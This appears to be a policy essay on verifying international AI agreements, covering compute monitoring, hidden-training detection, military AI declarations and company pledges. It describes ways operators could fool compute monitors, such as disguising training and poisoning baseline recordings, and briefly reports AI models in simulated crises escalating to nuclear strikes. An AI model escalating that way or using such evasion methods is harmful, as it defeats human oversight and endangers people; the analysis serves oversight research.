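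These studies split verification into four checks: whether the operator has described its computing honestly, whether the computing it described obeys the rule, whether it is doing anything else on the chips it declared, and whether it has other chips elsewhere. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that one. If a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a breach at declared sites but a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, a cheat will use a hidden site and face a 40% chance of being caught.

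Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle check all of these claims by itself.

Security features built into a chip can prevent it from starting unless it runs approved system software. That software can sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a verifier run an agreed test on a model without seeing the model, and assures the owner that only that test ran. These features give the fullest view of what a chip did, but the evidence comes from the inspected party's own chips. They also have a poor security record, with Intel counting 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. If the chips in service proved too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

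Network taps, which are separate devices that both sides have examined, would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts would then compare the sample with the work the operator declared. The operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Tapping every link would also require redesigning some of the hardware beside the chips.

Physical sensors would record power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. A small, jointly guarded computer cluster would re-run random pieces of the declared work to check that the results roughly match. The verifier would then add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for the power the chips drew. This calculation always has some error, so a small undeclared job could go undetected.

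Under a whistleblower programme, staff would see some of what their employer had declared and regularly meet the verifiers in person, so they could report a lie without having to make contact secretly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a precedent in American financial regulation, where whistleblowers can collect 10 to 30% of the penalties. Three of them shared $83 million for exposing misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 to settle the case.

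*Interviews.* Verifiers would question staff on an agreed list of subjects and look for stories that don't fit together.

*National intelligence.* Governments would use their own spies and intercepts, as they already do, without asking anyone's permission.

The last three methods depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed more than 1,200 to its Gemini models. A military project could use fewer people and vet them better, and it would need even fewer if AI systems did more of the engineering.

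Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and many small sites can now train a model together. They also describe a way to restrict what a site can do instead of monitoring it. Training a model across many chips requires moving far more data between them than answering users' questions does. A verifier could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely within the group but give each group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The groups could still serve users but could hardly combine for a large training run.

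Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whose consent they need. The table draws on all three studies.

| Check | What it measures | Access needed | Readiness, by the researchers' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | None | Long used for nuclear sites; likely to find only large facilities |
| Customs and financial records | Shipments and purchases of chips | None from the suspect | Precedents exist in export control and policing |
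| Electricity supply | Energy reaching a site | None, or meters on the grid | More research needed to turn energy into an estimate of computing |
| Site inspection | Number and location of chips | Entry to data centres | Scher and Thiergart: could start immediately |
| Location signals from chips | How quickly a chip answers distant servers | New chips or an added processor | Needs chips that resist tampering |
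| Security features in chips | Code, data and models that ran | Approved software on every chip | Baker and colleagues: open to evasion until substantial progress |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices inside the data centre | The same; strongest version needs new hardware |
| Physical sensors and re-runs | Power, heat, emissions; whether results repeat | Sensors on site and a trusted cluster | The same; some problems unsolved |
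| Limits on connections | Caps the data leaving a group of chips | Entry, but not the code | Scher and Thiergart: minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure add-on processor | Chip memory and connections | A sealed device beside each chip | Scher and Thiergart: under two years to design and test one version |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Regular contact with staff | Little preparation; reliability unclear |
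| National intelligence | Anything spies can reach | None | In use; reliability unclear |

The only firm time estimate in these studies is two years for the add-on processor, and it leaves out fitting the devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the approaches they cover need years of research first. Baker and colleagues list the open problems but don't estimate when they will be solved. They report $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a wider group in 2025. Governments that wanted these tools quickly could spend far more, but some of the work, such as trying to break a finished device, can't start until the device is built.

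### Checking a paused training run

Suppose a government declares that a data centre with 20,000 AI chips has paused training a large model. If the whole site went idle, its electricity use would fall sharply, and anyone with a meter on the supply cable could confirm it. But operators rarely leave such expensive equipment idle, so the chips might instead run a finished model for users, which engineers call inference.

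When the chips are busy, a data centre's total power use does little to distinguish training from inference, but its rhythm is more informative. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole building's power use rises and falls in step. Inference has no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings taken twice a second, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

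A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. A verifier would do better to reach one verdict per day. The researchers' program caught 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even when the operator used the strongest disguise they tried. At that rate, watching 100 honest sites for a year would still produce about 37 false alarms, and each would need follow-up that the parties had agreed on beforehand. In small-scale training, the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result.

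The meter could establish that the site is probably not running a large training job of the usual kind. It couldn't identify which model the site was training, so it couldn't confirm that an operator had paused one model while openly training others. Other work with a similar cycle would also trigger the meter. The figures come from a mathematical model of a data centre, not a real one.

A verifier can use chip records to judge whether an operator has enough spare computing to continue a paused run in secret. In a 30-day month, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If the verifier can match 90% of those to inference that really happened, about 1.4 million remain unexplained. If the paused run needs another 10 million chip-hours, the operator would take about seven months to finish it with those unexplained hours. This gives the verifier a usable estimate of how long cheating would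 take, but the estimate depends entirely on an accurate chip count, which requires inspectors and cameras, or chips that report their own location.

A workload check tests whether the declared inference is genuine. The verifier re-runs random pieces of it on a trusted cluster and compares the answers. The verifier can also compare the chips' current draw with earlier recordings of inference. If the operator sealed a copy of the paused model on the day of the pause, the verifier could later check whether the model in use matched it. A more capable model would suggest that training had continued somewhere.

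The hardest part is detecting training that continues at another site. The operator could send a copy of the half-trained model to an undeclared site, and the original data centre would still pass every test. Satellites and customs records might find a second site of the same size, but they would probably be worse at finding several small ones working together. Scher and Thiergart therefore think monitoring may have to cover quite small data centres. The developer could also run smaller experiments at the declared site, below the level that any of these methods can detect, and might come out of the pause with better training techniques that let it train faster.

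Classified sites leave a bigger gap because monitors may be unable to inspect them even when everyone knows they exist. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at once. A monitor checking its training would learn how fast the country can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. A meter outside the fence would intrude less than an inspector, but it would still show when the site was busy. If the parties exempt such sites, a paused training run can move to one, and strong checks elsewhere would hardly matter.

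### What researchers have built and tested

Until recently, most of these methods were only proposals. In April 2026, the survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. It also warned that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The October simulations by Kimpson and colleagues gave false-alarm rates for distinguishing training from inference, but Kimpson and colleagues acknowledged that the problem of other workloads that resemble training remained unsolved.

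Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran one of three experiments that year on real chips. They used readings that chips already report, such as power and memory use, to distinguish training from other work with about 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. When they disguised the training, accuracy on the hardest cases fell to between 43% and 87%. Their method also relies on readings from equipment that the operator controls.

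Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a sensor, which an operator can't reprogram, around a chip's power cable. Their program was 97% accurate on kinds of model that were new to it. One disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a second test brought it back to at least 98%.

Both teams trained their programs on examples of what to look for, which makes the programs weaker against new methods of cheating. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip while it did only permitted work, and had a program flag anything that looked different. Over 23.4 hours of recordings, he hid training among inference, using disguises the program had never seen. It caught all 188 hidden episodes that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

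These numbers are impressive, but they come from a very small setting. The chip ran a model with 168 million parameters, while leading models are thousands of times larger and spread over thousands of chips. Kimpson did not test an operator who studied the detector and adjusted to it, but he did test bad initial recordings. If the inspectors forgot to record some permitted activity, the monitor could raise constant alarms, which would at least show that something was wrong. If the operator managed to slip some training into the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Testing the monitor with known training exposed some of these failures but not all. The inspectors' first visit therefore matters more than the months of monitoring that follow, and a suspicious host has the most reason to control that visit.

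Some pieces of the chip-based layer are also in use. Several chip designers have released or announced confidential computing, and Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic, in a pilot that everyone involved wanted to work. Network taps are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would log all traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checking. None of the work on mutually trusted clusters, sealed add-on processors or tracking chips from the factory has reached a trial between rival governments.

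### The case that it cannot work

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, regard verification against a hostile government as almost impossible. They argue that the same AI model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack without any change in inventory that an inspector could see, and that inspectors cannot cap computing time, trained models, engineers or electricity. They expect China to sign and cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They propose instead denying chips and chipmaking tools to China and its partners and moving as fast as possible.

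According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that contains most of the argument about verification, and the authors edited it. The argument deserves an answer whoever drafted it, but the section contains no examination of the proposed methods to support its claim that monitoring can't work.

The point about the legal brief holds for trained models. A general-purpose model that an army already has can switch from logistics to targeting without drawing noticeably different power, and none of the sensors described here would catch the change. The point is much weaker for training, which occupies thousands of chips for months. Computing time is one of the easier things to measure, and a clamp on a cable has already been used to distinguish training from inference.

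Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also needs some of the same tools. They want to deny chips to China, which requires knowing where chips go, and they want controls that cover chips already sold. They cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that tracking is currently poor, which weakens the case for export controls about as much as the case for a treaty that relies on tracking. Tracking might even be easier under a treaty, because its members would have agreed to declare their chips, whereas smugglers have not.

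The reply can't remove their doubt about motives. If a government expects a lasting advantage from being first, better sensors won't make it want a limit. Daley accepts this and looks for a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China would only have to declare large training runs in advance. Both could continue their runs without surprising each other. Runs would still have to be detected quickly, because discovering one after the model is finished and copied gives no warning.

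Fujimoto and Benz are sceptical for a different reason. They want arms control for military AI but think the tools are missing and that the time may not be right yet. For now they favour confidence-building measures, steps such as notification or data exchange that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons. They are partly worried about how AI models behave. In simulated crises, researchers have found models escalating suddenly and occasionally choosing nuclear strikes. Power meters cannot measure that tendency, and the compute studies don't suggest they can. Baker and colleagues treat writing good tests for dangerous behaviour as a separate unsolved problem. Inspectors could therefore one day establish, with physical evidence that both sides accept, that a state had not trained a large new model, but still have no agreed way to show that its existing models were safe to connect to weapons.

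An earlier study, Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), is more hopeful. It concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would shrink to a level that governments successfully managed in nuclear arms control. The preparations are substantial, since governments would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system that they could quickly complete once they had the will. The conclusion concerns AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it does not suggest that limits on drones could be checked.

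The nuclear test ban also offers a precedent for doing the technical work before governments are ready to agree. Daley describes how an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the ban's monitoring system. Work on AI will have less time. He also warns that better analysis can expose secrets, because software that can spot a hidden training run in a stream of readings can also extract other sensitive information from it. The inspected state then offers less data, which raises doubts and leads its rival to ask for more access. He wants the parties to test what a monitoring method leaks as carefully as what it detects.

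### Who could use these tools

A government can require a company on its territory to install meters, keep chip records and admit inspectors, and a company has less power to resist than a foreign state. Most of the methods would work at least as well on companies as on states, since the government can also prosecute people who tamper with the equipment. Without a legal requirement, a company could invite auditors in, and a cloud provider that rents it chips could report what it sees. Journalists, customers and the public could make almost none of these checks themselves. But the government may not use its powers if it is buying the forbidden work itself.

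The inspector of a state would be a rival or an international body, and it would need the state's consent for anything beyond satellites, trade records and spying. Meters on supply cables are probably the easiest request, because nobody has to enter the building. The parties would still have to agree on who builds the meter, who guards it and what happens after an alarm.

The owner of a classified network decides who may inspect it. A legislature's auditors or an internal inspector could use the same tools if they had clearance, and report a conclusion without revealing the evidence. A foreign government would have to trust their report. An AI company may be able to run its own safeguards on the network if its contract allows. Checks that depend on large-scale computing would mostly be useless, because an army using a finished model to pick targets may need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues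 doubt that sensors would notice such small-scale use, or that enough people would know about it for one of them to disclose it. They think network taps or security features in the chips might reveal it, and those are the layers of verification that still need the most work.

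## What states have declared about military AI

No instrument can yet show whether an army's software picks its own targets, so outsiders have to judge most governments by what they put in writing. Governments have written a good deal about military AI, but very little of it limits what they may build, and much of it is worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

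The Pentagon's order on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The order doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, and never uses the phrase, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. People often assume that it does require one. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

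Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle over a valley for two hours and destroy any enemy radar that switches on. Nobody chooses the specific radar, so the drone counts as autonomous and needs the senior review. If an operator had selected a specific group of radars beforehand, the same drone would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the review. The commander in the first case may still have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the valley, the two hours and the kind of target.

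The written requirements for the senior review are demanding. Before a weapon enters formal development, the three reviewing officials check that lawyers have done a preliminary review, that commanders will be able to exercise judgment, and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, break off or ask the operator. Before fielding, they check that realistic tests have confirmed this, that the legal review is complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. If the weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs a new review.

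But the armed services decide which weapons to submit, and the department's working group advises them on whether a weapon needs a review only when they ask. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either no project had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch reported that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had been through the review, an official replied that he could not comment on individual systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has screened out bad weapons or has never been used.

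The directive does not define the "urgent military need" that justifies a waiver. Laws passed since 2023 have tightened oversight a little by requiring the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, explain any change to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Legislators can therefore learn of a waiver without waiting for an audit, though the public may learn of it only if a legislator discloses it.

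However, notice alone can't stop a change. Deputy secretaries signed both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, and a successor can sign a weaker one. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year. The clause on the update calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not mention human judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text since. Even if the next version keeps every safeguard, a foreign government can't rely much on a promise that officials reconsider annually, because its own weapons programmes take far longer than a year. A revision could also change what AI companies have agreed to, where their contracts tie limits on autonomous weapons to the department's rules.

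### A department that wants more autonomy

The Pentagon's other 2026 documents make the directive harder to rely on. In January the department launched an "AI-first" strategy that would apply AI "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student study commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, contrasts this strategy with the Biden administration's emphasis on testing and risk assessment.

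The targeting doctrine that the Joint Staff revised in April goes further. According to NDTV, the drafters wrote in its chapter on the future that the speed of war and rivals' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also wrote that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but did not supply any.

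Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance is stronger than anything in the directive, but it is a spokesperson's description of current practice, which the department could change without breaking its own rules. The description may well be accurate, and it is compatible with a doctrine under which that practice is expected to change.

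On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His memorandum of the same day set out a path to establishing it by 1 October 2027, and the army then ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and breaching systems by fiscal year 2028. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes both orders. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that further deadlines followed in December. None of this breaks the directive, which never forbade autonomous weapons. But a review that delays a weapon by a year is a bigger problem for the department when it has promised to field that weapon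 within two, so officials have more reason to use the waiver or interpret the exemptions broadly.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

The United States tried to spread its approach abroad. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and on its last day the United States released a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among the states that endorsed it, but China and Russia did not.

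The declaration asks governments to use military AI in line with international law, and to develop it with methods and data that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel", so each military audits itself. Governments also promise to publish appropriate information about how they apply the declaration, but each decides what is appropriate. The first draft included a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 left it out.

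The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, revived that commitment in a non-binding "blueprint for action". According to The Japan Times, 60 of the 96 participating countries backed it, including the United States. China and Israel did not. The Japan Times lists Russia among the countries that refused, but GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that Russia was not invited.

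At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the closing document, and the share signing fell from about 63% to 41%. The United States joined China in refusing, less than three years after launching a declaration of its own. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to limit themselves while their adversaries carry on.

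In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, a race 1, racing alone 4 and holding back alone 0. If the other side holds back, racing earns 4 instead of 3. If the other side races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. So both race and get 1 each.

This explains why governments might not limit their weapons, but not why they would refuse to sign. The summit's document was non-binding and gave nobody the right to check compliance, so a cynical government should have signed it and raced anyway. Washington and Beijing must have expected signing to harm them in some way, perhaps because critics at home and abroad would quote the document against them, or else they objected to the process itself. Grantland and colleagues point to the complaint in the Trump administration's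 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulations or cultural agendas at odds with American values.

The refusals may therefore be more informative than the signatures. A government that signs a text with no verification reveals little about its plans, but one that passes up an easy chance to look responsible probably wants to avoid restricting its future choices.

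### Nuclear launches and the US–China talks

The United States and China have agreed on one point about military AI, the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it at a meeting in Lima in November 2024. They signed nothing, and each government published its own account of the meeting.

Two months earlier China had declined to back the Seoul blueprint, which seems similar but covers "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use them. If an AI system read radar data, concluded that missiles were on their way and gave a president four minutes to respond, the president would still decide, which would satisfy the Lima sentence. It is much less clear whether people would have been in control of everything that led to the decision.

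No outsider could verify either version, since neither country will open its nuclear command systems. The promise is still among the more believable ones about military AI because neither side gives up much by keeping it, as a leader gains almost nothing by letting software start a nuclear war. According to Bruun and colleagues, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged every nuclear-armed state in 2025 to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A wider promise that also covered early warning and targeting advice would restrict things that armed forces want to do.

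In September 2026, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, China and the United States announced an official dialogue on AI. Regular meetings could help each side understand the other's rules and could later produce limits. Until the two governments agree on limits, outsiders can only check whether the meetings take place.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

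In April 2018 China's delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. A state under such a ban could build, test and stockpile the weapons, and would break its commitment only by using them. China also defined the weapons very narrowly. They had to be lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Any weapon with an off switch would fall outside this definition, and few armies would want a weapon without one.

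The current talks include a similar dispute over the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it in the description of the weapons being discussed. Most states wanted to delete it, because killing depends on how a weapon is used, and a rule about lethal weapons might not cover weapons that injure people or destroy property. Bruun and colleagues think such technical disagreements reflect what each state wants to exempt.

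The parties now accept that humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and restricting the rest. The parties have not agreed which weapons to ban and which to restrict, or whether the rules should be binding.

| Party | Position |
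|---|---|
| Russia | Opposes a new binding instrument; campaigners blamed it for most of the obstruction in November 2026 |
| United States | Opposes a new binding instrument; regards human control and judgment as useful guidance, not existing legal duties |
| Israel | Opposed binding rules in November 2026; questions whether human control should apply at every stage, from design to use |
| China | Proposed a narrow ban on use in 2018; abstained in the 2025 UN vote on autonomous weapons |
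| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | Want negotiations to start, and most want binding rules |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Wants binding rules within a year, a ban on using the weapons against people, and a limit to military targets |

The Pentagon's directive requires American weapons to allow human judgment, but in Geneva the United States argues that the law does not require this. If that is right, the requirement is a policy that the Pentagon chose and may drop. In March 2026 the American delegation reportedly opposed the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care" instead, which many other delegations considered too weak.

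A state's position can also change quickly when its government changes. In December 2024 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. A year later it voted against the next one, alongside Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, while 164 states voted in favour. Bruun and colleagues partly attribute the reversal to the change of administration.

Support for negotiations grew from 42 parties in September 2025 to more than 70 in March 2026. By the review conference in November, nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Mother Jones (2026), but the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Associated Press, published in the Los Angeles Times) reports that a proposal by seven countries to open negotiations on a rule book fell short. Izumi Nakamitsu,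 the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement under way by the end of 2026.

The new mandate leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The mandate itself would be difficult to violate, since a state that attended every meeting and objected to every draft would still have helped to elaborate the rules.

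States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva talks, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would avoid the veto, but the countries building the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out. As Downs and his colleagues argued, states mostly join agreements they already mean to keep. Such a treaty might still put pressure on suppliers and allies. It would also need a way to check compliance. The Geneva draft has sections on definitions, humanitarian law, prohibitions, measures to ensure compliance with humanitarian law, and accountability, but no separate section on verification of the kind in the missile treaties.

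### Libya and Ukraine

Even a clear ban would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell when an army had broken it, and Libya illustrates the problem. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on fighting the year before, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down and attacked Haftar's retreating troops and convoys. It said these weapons could attack without a data link to the operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

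News outlets around the world reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon, though the panel had not quite claimed that. It described what the Kargu-2 could do, but documented no attack in which the drone chose its own target and identified no one killed that way. Its wording also left open the possibility that remotely piloted drones had carried out the attacks. The head of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, later said that the drone cannot attack a person unless an operator chooses the target. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, and experts still disagree about what happened.

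Wreckage can show that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, sales material can show what the maker claimed for it, and a survivor can describe a drone diving at a truck. More evidence of this kind would not show whether an operator picked the truck on a screen or the software found it, because the evidence would be the same either way. The drone's logs could answer the question, as could the operator and perhaps the manufacturer, but neither the operator nor the manufacturer had a reason to open its records. Under the scheme that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, the attacker would have had to produce a sealed recording, but no treaty required anyone to make one.

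In Ukraine the use of AI is much better documented, but it is no easier to tell which decisions are made by humans and which by machines. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war carry AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. This helps because jamming often cuts the pilot's link to the drone near the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds.

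Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous if a person chose the target and the software only steers towards it. But suppose the truck drives behind a barn during those 18 seconds, and the software locks on to a different truck that comes out. The drone has selected a target, though nobody intended it to. Observers who found the second truck would not know about the first, and even the pilot might not know the drone had switched targets if the video had already cut out.

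In 2023, by contrast, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human involvement, on a small scale. Outsiders have little way of confirming this either, and Saker had as much reason to advertise its drone's autonomy as STM had to deny that its own drone was autonomous.

Outsiders can establish quite a lot about which weapons armies have, roughly what those weapons can do and whom they hit. They usually can't tell who or what made the decision in a given attack. Most declarations on military AI base their limits on human control or judgment, so outsiders usually lack the evidence to check whether states comply.

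### Partial substitutes for inspection

Confidence-building measures are less demanding than inspections. In his 2025 report on military AI, Guterres encouraged states to develop them regionally, and the governments that sent him their views listed transparency and confidence-building among the priorities for future talks. Several proposals borrow from the Cold War. In a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 accord in which the American and Soviet navies agreed to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and meet regularly to discuss close calls. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles and keeping them out of certain areas.

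Such an agreement would address the danger of mistaking a malfunction for an attack, rather than the danger of cheating. If an unmanned boat rams a warship, the warship's government needs to know whether someone ordered it or the software failed, and it may have minutes to decide. A prior agreement on what to say and whom to call would make an honest explanation easier to give but not easier to verify, since a government that ordered the attack could also blame the software. A channel also helps only if someone answers, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

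Keeping autonomous vehicles out of an agreed area is easier to check, because satellites, radar and ships can track where a vehicle goes. The two sides would still have to treat any unmanned vehicle in the area as a violation, since they could not tell from its path whether a person was steering. Banning all small armed drones to catch the autonomous ones is broad in the same way, but armies might accept an area ban more readily because it covers one stretch of water instead of a whole arsenal. Marking autonomous vehicles is a weaker measure, because a government could leave the marker off the ones it most wanted to hide.

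Governments could make more use of legal reviews of weapons. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined the protocol, but a Pentagon directive requires a legal review of autonomous weapons. Governments rarely publish these reviews, and the protocol doesn't require them to.

Suppose an army published a review saying it had approved a drone to attack only armoured vehicles, within 20 kilometres of its launch point and for no more than 30 minutes. If journalists then found the drone's wreckage beside a burnt-out bus 60 kilometres behind the front, they would have good evidence that something had gone wrong, without reading any code. The cause might be a malfunction or a breach, but the army would have something specific to explain. The published limits would replace a vague promise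 of appropriate judgment with a claim about places, times and targets that outsiders can sometimes check.

Armies have good reasons to resist publishing their weapon reviews. An enemy who knew that a drone attacked only armoured vehicles would disguise its tanks or move its troops in buses. A government that did publish could still avoid embarrassment by publishing generous limits or blacking out the useful parts. A review also covers a weapon only as it was at the time, so a software update could make the published version obsolete. The Pentagon requires a new senior review when a change goes substantially beyond what officials approved, but its own officials decide which changes are substantial.

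A defence ministry could much more easily publish annual counts of the autonomous weapons it had reviewed, approved and rejected, and of the reviews it had waived. The Pentagon already has to report to Congress on approvals, deployments and waivers, and an enemy could learn almost nothing about any design from the totals. Outsiders could not confirm the numbers, but they would notice a year with five waivers and no rejections, or a ministry that stopped publishing.

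## What companies have pledged, and what audits and disclosures show

AI companies publish their usage policies, so anyone who keeps old copies can check for changes. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened a public limit on military work. Comparing versions reveals how the limits changed, but much less about what the companies' customers did before or after.

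### Google

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone footage. The Intercept and Gizmodo exposed the contract the following March. According to The Intercept (2018), Google tried to conceal its role by working through another firm, ECS Federal. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nearly a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Google told its cloud staff that it would not renew the contract.

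Google's decision to withdraw from Project Maven was a costly signal because the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, though executives had played it down as a $9 million contract. But Google kept working on Maven until March 2019 and did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

A week after the announcement, Pichai published AI principles for Google. He wrote that the company would not build or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. Google also ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". It would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

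This rule might not have stopped Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage arguably has the principal purpose of recognising vehicles, and a lawyer could say that it facilitates a strike only indirectly. The employees who protested would presumably have disagreed, and the principles named nobody outside Google to settle the question.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its list of forbidden applications with three broad tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. It still promised to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to weigh benefits against risks. Both ideas were already in the 2018 text, so Google kept its general commitments and removed those that named weapons and surveillance. Outsiders can often tell whether a company is building a weapon, but rarely whether it weighed the benefits properly.

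Google announced the new principles in *Responsible AI*, a post mainly about its annual report on the subject, without mentioning that it was dropping the weapons ban. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson pointed to the same post, according to Fortune (2025). In a letter to Google, Senator Markey's office objected that the post's closest reference to the change was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly.

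Google said it made the update mainly because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people and because democracies should lead in a global competition over it. The first reason is partly fair, because a company that sells a general model can't easily say what its principal purpose is. The second worries me more when it comes to future promises, since competition would justify dropping almost any limit that loses Google business.

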